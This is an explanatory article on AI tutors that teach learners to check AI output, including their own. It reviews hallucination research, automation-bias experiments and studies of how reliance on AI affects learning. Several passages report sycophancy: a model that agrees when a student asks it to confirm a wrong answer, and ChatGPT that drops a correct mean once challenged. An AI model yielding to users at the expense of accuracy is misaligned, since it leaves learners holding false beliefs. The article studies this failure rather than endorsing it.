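# AI tutors that teach learners to scrutinize AI outputs, including their own

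## What it means for a tutor to teach scrutiny of AI

An AI tutor is a system that helps a person learn by explaining, asking questions and giving feedback. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce new text. Tutoring software is older than these models, but it used to be slow and expensive to make. People wrote every teaching method, piece of subject knowledge and feedback rule by hand for early systems such as AutoTutor (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*). Today a developer can make a conversational tutor with a single prompt. Khanmigo, the tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy, reaches millions of students.

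Language models also hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) distinguishes between tutoring hallucinations that contradict the learner's own work, another part of the same reply, or the facts of the subject.

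A tutor that teaches scrutiny of AI helps learners check what AI systems tell them, including the tutor's own replies, so that they accept what is right and reject what is wrong. This is hard because learners are checking claims about a subject they are still learning.

### Why learners miss a tutor's mistakes

People test a new claim against what they already know. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that a learner needs only "anchors, not answers" for this, meaning enough related knowledge for a false claim to conflict with it. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which users of a statistics chatbot had only about a 15% chance of reporting its planted errors. Some saw no reason to check answers that did not conflict with their own knowledge. That is a sensible rule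 for an expert but a bad one for a novice, who may know too little to notice a conflict.

Some AI mistakes are easier for students to catch than others. A student can detect an invented citation by looking it up, but needs subject knowledge to spot flawed reasoning. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes that reasoning errors go unnoticed, especially by novices. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it oneself, makes students even less likely to catch mistakes.

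A tutor's tone gives the learner only a weak indication of whether an answer is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who believed every unhedged answer would still have been misled four times in ten. Wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This weak link between wording and correctness should worry a teacher more than the error rates themselves, which are a poor guide to ordinary tutoring because half of the questions were defective on purpose and the models ran with little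 or no step-by-step reasoning.

### The four outcomes of reliance

An AI output is either right or wrong, and the learner either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The names in brackets come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

| | Learner accepts the output | Learner rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Under-reliance (detrimental overriding) |
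| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective overriding) |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. These terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, warns that a person's stated trust does not show whether they rely on AI appropriately.

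A small experiment shows why both kinds of failure have to count. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave fifty undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot; eight suggestions were sound and six contained deliberate mistakes. A student who accepted everything would have relied appropriately in 8 cases of 14, or 57%, and swallowed all six mistakes. One who rejected everything would have scored 43% with no over-reliance at all, and got no use out of the chatbot. Neither has judged anything. A tutor could bring over-reliance down to zero simply by making itself unbelievable, and for that reason the standard here is whether learners tell right from wrong, not whether they trust AI less. (How to measure that is a subject of its own.)

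The table simplifies real learning in two ways. It counts a learner who already had the right answer and sees the tutor agree as "accepts, right", even though the learner didn't rely on the tutor. For this reason, most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Also, on an open question, a learner can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

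There is also disagreement about what "appropriate" should mean, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not defined it well. The table uses results as the standard, while Kubsch uses the evidence the learner holds. By Kubsch's standard, someone who believes a claim that nothing in their knowledge counts against has judged well, even if the claim is false. This seems fair as a judgment of the learner, but the learner still has a false belief, and a tutor can supply the reason for doubt that the learner lacks. Results are therefore the better standard for judging the tutor, however one judges the learner.

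### Three things a learner can examine

A tutor can teach students to scrutinize output from other AI systems. If a student brings in a chatbot's summary of the causes of a war, for example, the tutor can act as a second reader and ask where each claim comes from. Students need this help. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a pilot study in which students who judged a ChatGPT answer without any sources praised it for its detail and for covering everything. This is the easier case because the tutor doesn't have to question itself, although a tutor that runs on a similar model may well share the other system's mistakes.

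The tutor's own factual claims are harder for learners to scrutinize. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, then apologised and agreed when the student asked whether it wasn't 12.167. This student had a number to compare with ChatGPT's, but learners often have no such number when the claim is a definition or a causal explanation.

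Scrutiny also covers the tutor's judgement of the learner's own work. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a statistics mock exam in Munich in January 2024. Although the model was given the lecturers' solutions, 167 pieces (7%) contained an error. For example, ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income went with 0.3021 euros more spent on holidays, but the feedback marked them wrong and gave the figure as 30 cents. Most of them probably noticed that mistake. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about fluent but wrong explanations of concepts, which students can hardly identify.

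In their counts, feedback on correct answers contained an error about 2.6% of the time, and feedback on incorrect answers about 11%. The students who were already confused were therefore the most likely to get bad feedback and the least able to notice it. GPT-4 is an old model by now and newer ones should err less often, but that alone would not shift the remaining errors to students who can catch them.

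AI tutors can also mistakenly accept wrong answers. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a programming student wrote that some code removed everything except the text items from a list, when it actually removed the text items, and an AI tutor accepted the description. The student noticed the mistake only when the tutor showed model answers, and dismissed it as AI forgetting things.

Learners need different habits for scrutinizing different kinds of AI output. For another system's output, the natural question is where it comes from, and for a factual claim, it is what else would have to be true. When a tutor marks an answer wrong, the learner can compare the verdict with her own working, but she also has a stake in the outcome. Pushing back is not a reliable test, because the tutor may give way even when she is wrong. *Where LLMs Fail* (Choi and Smith, 2026) points out that a model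 will often agree when a student asks it to confirm an incorrect answer. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Courses, disclaimers and withheld answers

Three familiar practices look like this behaviour and differ from it.

A course about AI teaches general lessons. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, want students to learn how AI systems work so that they trust them less blindly. Brookings' *Understanding accuracy and credibility of information*, a tip sheet for parents, recommends checking an AI's information against at least three other reliable sources. This is decent advice, but it does not tell a student which sentence of a long explanation to check. Pitts and colleagues found no significant link between students' self-rated AI literacy and either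 over-reliance or under-reliance. Knowledge of programming was associated with less under-reliance (a correlation of −0.44) and more appropriate reliance (0.37). This evidence is weak because it is only correlational and comes from fifty students, but it is consistent with Kubsch's argument that knowing how AI works is neither necessary nor sufficient for checking it well.

A blanket disclaimer is a warning that does not vary with the claim, such as "I can make mistakes". Because it is true of every reply, it cannot help anyone decide which replies to trust. Mishra and colleagues make the more general point that without cues that vary from case to case, a person has no basis for following advice one time and overriding it the next.

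A tutor that withholds answers is the easiest to confuse with one that teaches scrutiny, because both make the learner work. *TACT* (2026) describes Khanmigo, OpenAI's Study Mode and Anthropic's Claude for Education as products that use prompts or interaction rules to encourage guided questions, hints and Socratic dialogue. There are good reasons to withhold answers, though Adak and colleagues caution that a tutor's adherence to a limit on help is not evidence that learners benefit. Withholding answers leaves the thinking to the learner but does not ensure that the tutor is right. A hint can rest on a false belief just as an answer can, and a series of questions can lead a student to a wrong conclusion that she believes she reached on her own.

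### An example: what p = 0.03 means

Suppose a statistics student compares the exam marks of two groups, one of which revised with flashcards. Her software returns p = 0.03. She asks an AI tutor what this means, and the tutor replies that there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis (that flashcards make no difference) is true.

The reply is wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed *if the null hypothesis is true*. If D stands for such data and H₀ for the null hypothesis, the p-value is P(D | H₀), but the tutor described P(H₀ | D). *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014) explains that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so its result cannot be the probability of that hypothesis.

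A coin shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Take one from your pocket, toss it five times, and suppose it lands heads every time. A fair coin does this once in 32 attempts, so in a test of whether the coin favours heads, p is about 0.03. Hardly anyone would conclude that the coin has only a 3% chance of being fair. If one coin in a thousand had two heads and all the others were fair, the chance would be

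P(fair | five heads) = (0.999 × 1/32) / (0.999 × 1/32 + 0.001 × 1) ≈ 0.97.

That is 97%, and it depends on how common trick coins are, about which the p-value contains no information.

The misreading is old. The American Statistical Association ruled it out in a formal statement, which Retraction Watch covered in *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) recounts a quiz with six false statements about a significance test. None of the 44 students marked all six as false, and only 6 of the 30 people who taught statistics did. So our student may have heard the mistake from a human teacher, in which case the tutor's answer will match what she already believes. The best current models would probably get this definition right, but the example stands in for errors on less familiar topics, and a reader can see exactly what is wrong.

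Now compare three versions of the reply.

- **No warning.** "A p-value of 0.03 means that there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true."
- **Blanket disclaimer.** The same sentence, followed by: "I can make mistakes. Please check important information."
- **Claim-specific warning.** The same sentence, followed by: "I am not sure of this. The calculation of p assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so p may not be the chance that it is true. Look up the definition in your textbook and see what comes after the word 'if' or 'assuming'."

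If the tutor gives no warning, the student can judge a wrong statement only by her own knowledge, which is missing or misleading. A blanket disclaimer gives her no more reason to doubt that statement than anything else the tutor has said that evening, most of which was right. If she takes the disclaimer seriously, she either checks everything or becomes a little more suspicious of everything, and that suspicion leads her to reject right answers along with wrong ones.

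A claim-specific warning names one doubtful claim, the reason for doubt and a way to check it. This gives the novice the starting point she lacked. She can do the check in a minute, without statistical training or relying on the tutor's word. The warning also doesn't cast doubt on the rest of the explanation. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) states the underlying principle that a mathematics tutor's feedback should not be authoritative "when the system has no reason to be sure".

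If the tutor can work out the right definition, it should give that instead of this warning. The warning is for cases where there are signs that a claim may be wrong but the tutor cannot settle the question within the conversation.

Warning learners about specific claims may be the ideal, but it helps only if the tutor flags claims that are more likely to be wrong. The unprompted hedging that Sadi and colleagues measured barely did this. Learners might also treat every sentence without a warning as guaranteed, or read past the warnings. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. They followed the advice more when shown that the AI's assessments from the photos and from the specifications agreed, although the advice was no more accurate in those cases. Showing them that the two assessments disagreed, a warning sign, had no effect.

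Learners may heed a warning without learning anything from it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on what they learned. Experiments would have to show whether a warning about one claim does better. A fair test needs many correct replies, some with warnings attached, so that experimenters can count how many correct answers learners reject.

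## Automation bias: why people accept wrong advice from machines

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1990s, when computers were taking over more of the work of flying aircraft, and much of the controlled evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms. Those experiments matter for AI tutors because they tested the obvious remedies, such as telling people that the machine can be wrong, and several of them had no measurable effect.

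The bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A writer with a spelling checker makes a commission error by accepting a bad correction, and an omission error by overlooking a misspelled word that the program failed to underline. With a tutor, someone who believes a false definition makes a commission error. The programming student made an omission error by missing a backwards description of some code because the tutor did not object to it.

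Complacency is closely related to automation bias. It means monitoring a machine too little, so an operator who never looks at the gauges is complacent even on a day when the machine makes no mistakes. Automation bias appears only when a person makes a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both, which psychologists had mostly treated as separate subjects. They attributed both to attention drifting away from the information that would reveal a fault. On their account, complacency appears when a person is doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

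Automation bias also differs from trust, which guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it, according to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). A student may distrust a chatbot but still copy its answer because the homework is due at midnight.

Sensible deference can also look like bias. If a machine is right more often than you are and you can't check its answers, following it is the best you can do, even though it will sometimes be wrong. To show bias, an experimenter has to give people better evidence than the machine's advice and see whether they use it.

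### The flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and the figures.

Eighty undergraduates sat at a screen and used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and other buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map never would.

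Students who had the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students obeyed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of students obeyed all six and only one obeyed none, although the instrument that contradicted the aid was on the same screen.

The aid still made people better at the job overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid worked and lost about six where it failed. An employer who looked only at the total would be right to buy the aid. But the six lost responses were avoidable, because the students had perfect instruments in front of them.

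The students underrated the aid. It gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but their average estimate was about 82%. They still followed it against gauges that they knew to be perfect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept wrong advice because they trust machines too much. Beliefs did play some part, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44).

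One weakness is that the figure of 3.92 has no comparison group, because people without the aid cannot follow its advice. The participants were also students earning course credit. Their joystick task demanded constant attention, and they had nothing at stake if the simulated aircraft went wrong.

### Telling people that a machine can fail, and letting them see it fail

Skitka then tried to reduce the errors. In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some heard that they *could* check the aid against the gauges, some that they *must*, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

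The word "Verify" appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, as a blanket disclaimer would, and it made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must check did not reliably help, and neither did adding a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced only one of them. Students who heard the explanation obeyed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group told only that they could check. That is still more than 40%, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. With 96 crews spread over twelve conditions, small effects of the other measures could have gone undetected.

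Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared explanation with experience in a 2008 experiment using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. The operator could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. The simulation suited the study of complacency because every check was logged and the experimenters knew which readings a careful person would need for each diagnosis.

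*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which all 24 participants were told beforehand that an automated aid might fail. Half of them also saw it give false diagnoses during training, while for the others it worked perfectly until the test. In the test, the people who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when the aid was silent. About five participants (21%) followed a false diagnosis, too few to show whether the training also prevented that error.

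*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports the companion experiment from the same year, with the opposite kind of failure. For about half of the 23 engineering students, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults that occurred in training. The others trained with an aid that made no errors and were given a warning. All the students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults, in which the aid failed to report the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

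The first time the aid stayed silent, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silences in practice. By the second silence, the gap had almost closed (22% against 18%), apparently because the warned students had learned from the first one. When the aid then gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, about equally in both groups, so practice with silences had not protected them against wrong advice.

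The groups were tiny (18% here means two people), but the results of the two experiments are consistent. Experiencing an automation failure changed people's behaviour where a warning had not, but only for that kind of failure. If this holds for tutoring, a learner who has caught a chatbot inventing references may become careful about references but stay just as credulous about its reasoning. That prediction still needs testing, because nobody in these experiments was learning a school subject.

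Experience can also make people trust an aid too little. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), American students used an automated aid to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was hiding in slides of terrain. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Manzey and colleagues similarly found in their own simulator that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of good performance.

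Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why the aid might err prevented the collapse in trust. Students who had this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when the aid did not deserve it. This is a risk for tutors that talk about their own limits, because a general account of why language models make mistakes could reassure learners without helping them find any.

### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

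The simulator aids of the 1990s and 2000s showed short messages and covered a handful of faults, whereas a language model writes whole arguments on nearly any subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when some of those arguments are wrong. The trial recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

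Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional medical resources, or both. The experimenters left the recommendations unchanged for 22 doctors and planted errors in three of the six for the other 22. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors earned points for their reasoning as well as their final answer. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that support or oppose each one, for the best single diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

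Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single best diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or roughly 28 points of the reasoning score.

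Even after twenty hours of training, doctors lost 14 points when given wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

Some of the 14-point gap may also reflect the absence of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. A doctor who spotted a planted error and rejected the recommendation would still have been worse off than a colleague who received a correct one, because the colleague had help. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group with no AI. Skitka and colleagues had such a group, which allowed them to say that their aid caused people to miss events. Lack of help seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, given how many of the doctors read the recommendations.

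### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers and commentators offer several explanations. People save effort by relying on the machine instead of thinking the problem through. They see the machine as more authoritative than themselves. They feel that they share responsibility with the machine. With language models, they also mistake fluent writing for sound reasoning. All of these explanations are plausible, but the experiments support some much more strongly than others.

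The best-supported point is that people often fail to check other evidence. Skitka gave 200 students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. In one, an airliner's computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students saw both messages side by side, with a reliability figure for each source, and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average choice was 0.01. When the two sources differed in reliability, most students followed the more reliable one. The general preference for the computer disappeared when students didn't have to look for the contrary evidence, which suggests that the students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions without checking the gauges.

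The click logs from the life-support simulation are mostly consistent with this. Bahner and colleagues found that students who later fell for the false diagnosis had been opening an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught it. Yet a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Manzey and colleagues distinguish between people who notice the contradiction but side with the machine and people who look at the reading without taking it in. A reminder to check would not have helped in either case. Saving effort is the natural explanation for not opening the readings, but the logs don't show people's reasons.

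In Skitka's other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, students leaned towards acting when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether to act, whichever one indicated it. This suggests a rival explanation for the flight simulator results, where the aid's wrong instructions told people to press a button. They may have obeyed partly because they were inclined to act. A student reading an explanation is under less pressure to act.

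As for authority, the flight simulator shows that people can follow a machine without thinking highly of it. The evidence is mixed on whether learners see AI as more authoritative than a person. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* reviews experiments that put different labels on the same kind of feedback. In work by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus, people credited the source with more expertise when it was labeled AI, while in an experiment by Abendschein and colleagues, they rated a grader as more competent when it was labeled human. In the paper's own study, 27 programming students worked with one tutor they believed was human and another they believed was AI. The same person wrote the feedback in both sessions, and the students reported few consistent differences in how useful it was for learning.

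Little evidence beyond a strong correlation supports the idea that people accept wrong advice because they share responsibility with the machine. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events (0.44). But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so students who had relied on the aid may have described it that way whatever their reason for relying on it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the idea with professional pilots of aircraft that have computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is also only a correlation.

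The same pilots tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared. Asking people afterwards whether they checked is therefore unreliable, and the same caution should apply to surveys in which students say they verify a chatbot's answers.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency. NEJM Clinician introduces the physician trial with the phrase "fluency trap", but both groups of doctors read polished text from the same model, and the trial varied whether the content was right. A test of fluency would give people the same advice in smooth and in clumsy wording. The flight simulator experiment shows that automation bias doesn't require fluent text, since a few words on a screen were enough to cause it.

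### From the cockpit to the learner

Like learners, and unlike practicing pilots and doctors, most of the people in the simulator experiments were beginners. Skitka's students had two five-minute practice flights, and none of the engineering students in the companion experiment had used the life-support simulation before. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts.

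The larger difference is how easily each student can check the advice. A student in the flight simulator had a gauge next to the aid's message, knew how to read it and knew that it was always right. A statistics student given a false definition of a p-value has to check it against a textbook, and she has to know which phrase to look for. The simulator results suggest that people err mainly because they do not check, but a novice who does check may still miss the error.

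A learner who accepts a tutor's mistake may be showing sensible deference rather than automation bias, if the tutor is usually right and she cannot judge the matter herself. Urging people to be vigilant makes sense only if they are ignoring evidence in front of them.

The physicians are a closer match to learners using an AI tutor, because their advice came as fluent text and checking it took knowledge of the subject. They had medical degrees, reference works and a course in evaluating AI output, yet they still scored clearly lower when the recommendations were wrong. Beginners with none of these would probably be no better at resisting wrong advice, though the trial included no beginners.

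The bias could also be weaker in learning. Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with competing tasks, and a student reading an explanation does not have to fly a simulated aircraft at the same time. Students can also stop and think, which a simulated flight does not allow. This helps only if they use the time, and a student who wants to be finished may hurry anyway.

The evidence from automation is mixed on whether a tutor does less harm if it gives information and leaves the conclusion to the learner. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on aircraft in flight. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse with one that told them what to do than with one that only told them where the ice was. But in their own experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias regardless of how much of the task the aid took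 over. A wrong diagnosis misled people even without a recommended action, and a tutor's misleading hint could mislead learners in the same way.

Learning from a tutor's failures is also hard because learners may not notice them. In the companion experiment, experiencing failures worked partly because the students found out that the aid had failed. They recorded every fault, and after each block of training the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. Ordinary tutoring has no experimenter to do this, so a learner who doesn't notice that an explanation is wrong will count it as another good answer. The failures she does notice will tend to be easy to spot, such as arithmetic slips, and the life-support experiments give little reason to expect that these would make her more careful about a persuasive but false explanation.

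## What happens to learners who rely on AI tutors

People who warn that students rely too much on AI usually have one of two harms in mind. A student may believe something false because the AI was wrong, or she may learn nothing because the AI did the work that would have taught her. The second harm can occur even when the AI is right. A student who copies a correct solution to every homework problem may still be unable to solve the next one alone. Under the four outcomes of reliance, she relied appropriately each time because she accepted only correct answers.

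"Over-reliance" often covers two harms, forming false beliefs and losing practice, and one of the best-known experiments mixes them. The difference matters here because a learner who is good at checking AI output can avoid false beliefs and still lose the practice.

### Believing the tutor's mistakes

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment with the statistics chatbot, whose users had about a 15% chance of reporting its planted errors. The researchers built an online learning environment with practice problems, a textbook and a chatbot, which they programmed to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They could check the chatbot's replies by searching the web and report problems with a button on every reply, and the researchers offered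 a small bonus for reports.

Learners who encountered the errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none, according to Stevens News. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief that they could do the work (self-efficacy).

Some of this gap may have other causes, because the study was quasi-experimental, meaning that learners were not assigned to see errors purely at random. The errors also concerned the same topics as the practice problems, so the figures measure how much a wrong explanation harms the work that depends on it. An occasional error would do less harm across a whole course. Some people may have noticed an error without pressing the button, but if many had, their practice scores should have been higher.

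Some participants checked only the replies that conflicted with what they already knew. This habit fails novices, and it is even worse for people with a misconception, because a wrong reply that matches the misconception seems to confirm it and a correct reply seems suspicious. Other participants did not check at all, because the topic was new to them and they assumed the chatbot knew better.

Participants with less prior knowledge lost more on the practice problems when the chatbot erred, as did women. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. With 177 participants, these comparisons are rough. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, though distrust may also have made them doubt correct replies.

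A mathematics experiment had quite different results. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups that worked on the same twelve problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, one received feedback with errors half of the time, one received feedback that always contained an error, and one received no feedback. Learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson to measure what they had learned.

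The learners whose feedback always contained an error improved significantly, and by more than the learners who had no feedback. They were also more confused and took longer. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder about the problems as a result.

These results don't establish that errors are harmless. Learners whose feedback was wrong half of the time showed no significant gain, and a real tutor's feedback is closer to this mixture of right and wrong. With about 60 people in each group, this odd pattern may be noise. But it is also what we would expect if people soon recognize a source that is always wrong but can't tell when to trust one that is wrong half of the time.

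The two experiments are compatible if what matters most is whether learners notice the errors. Errors were easier to notice in the mathematics experiment. In its worst condition they never stopped, and a learner can check a calculation by redoing it, which does not work for a definition in statistics. The mathematics learners were also getting feedback on problems, whereas the statistics learners could ask the chatbot before they had an idea of their own to compare with its reply.

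The findings on prior knowledge fit this account less well. In the mathematics experiment, people who knew more were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much the errors affected their learning. An experiment that varied only how visible the errors were would settle the question. Until then, the statistics study seems the better guide to a tutor that is usually right, because learners in that study met plausible errors among other replies and nobody told them where the errors were.

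### Losing the practice

The most widely cited evidence that AI help can reduce learning comes from an autumn 2023 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, published in 2025. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers first reviewed a topic, and then students practised it for 90 minutes. Classes were randomly assigned to practise with a plain chatbot, with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or without AI. The students did this four times, with a different topic each time.

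Students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test that followed. Students with the hinting version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as students who had practised without AI.

The usual explanation is that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch, and their messages support this, since they often just asked for the answer. But the plain chatbot also got only half of the problems right, using a faulty method in 42% of cases and making arithmetic errors in 8%. The hinting version was given the correct solutions, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that it included input from teachers. So the two chatbots differed in how readily they gave answers and in how often they were right. Some of the 17% loss may come from errors students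 learned from the chatbot and some from lost practice, but the test scores cannot separate the two.

Three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) come closer to isolating the effect of lost practice. The researchers recruited 1,222 American adults online for two experiments on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave GPT-5 the solutions beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and weren't penalized for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

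| Final three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved (had AI / never had AI) | Skipped (had AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artefact of how people were excluded. Liu and colleagues excluded those who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. Exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six, which is the more believable figure for fractions.

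The evidence that AI made people give up is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the difference in skipping was not significant in the largest of the three experiments. People may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI. Participants were paid the same regardless of how well they did, and a student with an exam next week might try harder.

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI reported using it mainly to get answers, and 27% mainly for hints or clarification. Those who used it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who used it for hints or clarification and 77% for people who never had the AI. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start. All of this happened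 within about 15 minutes, so these experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

Other randomized experiments found that AI improved learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. Those with access to AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for students who had it write for them.

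Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with a textbook. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, which would lift an average student to about the 59th percentile. Students who could use the tutor from the beginning did better than students who first had to read on their own, which counts against the view that a tutor should always make learners struggle first.

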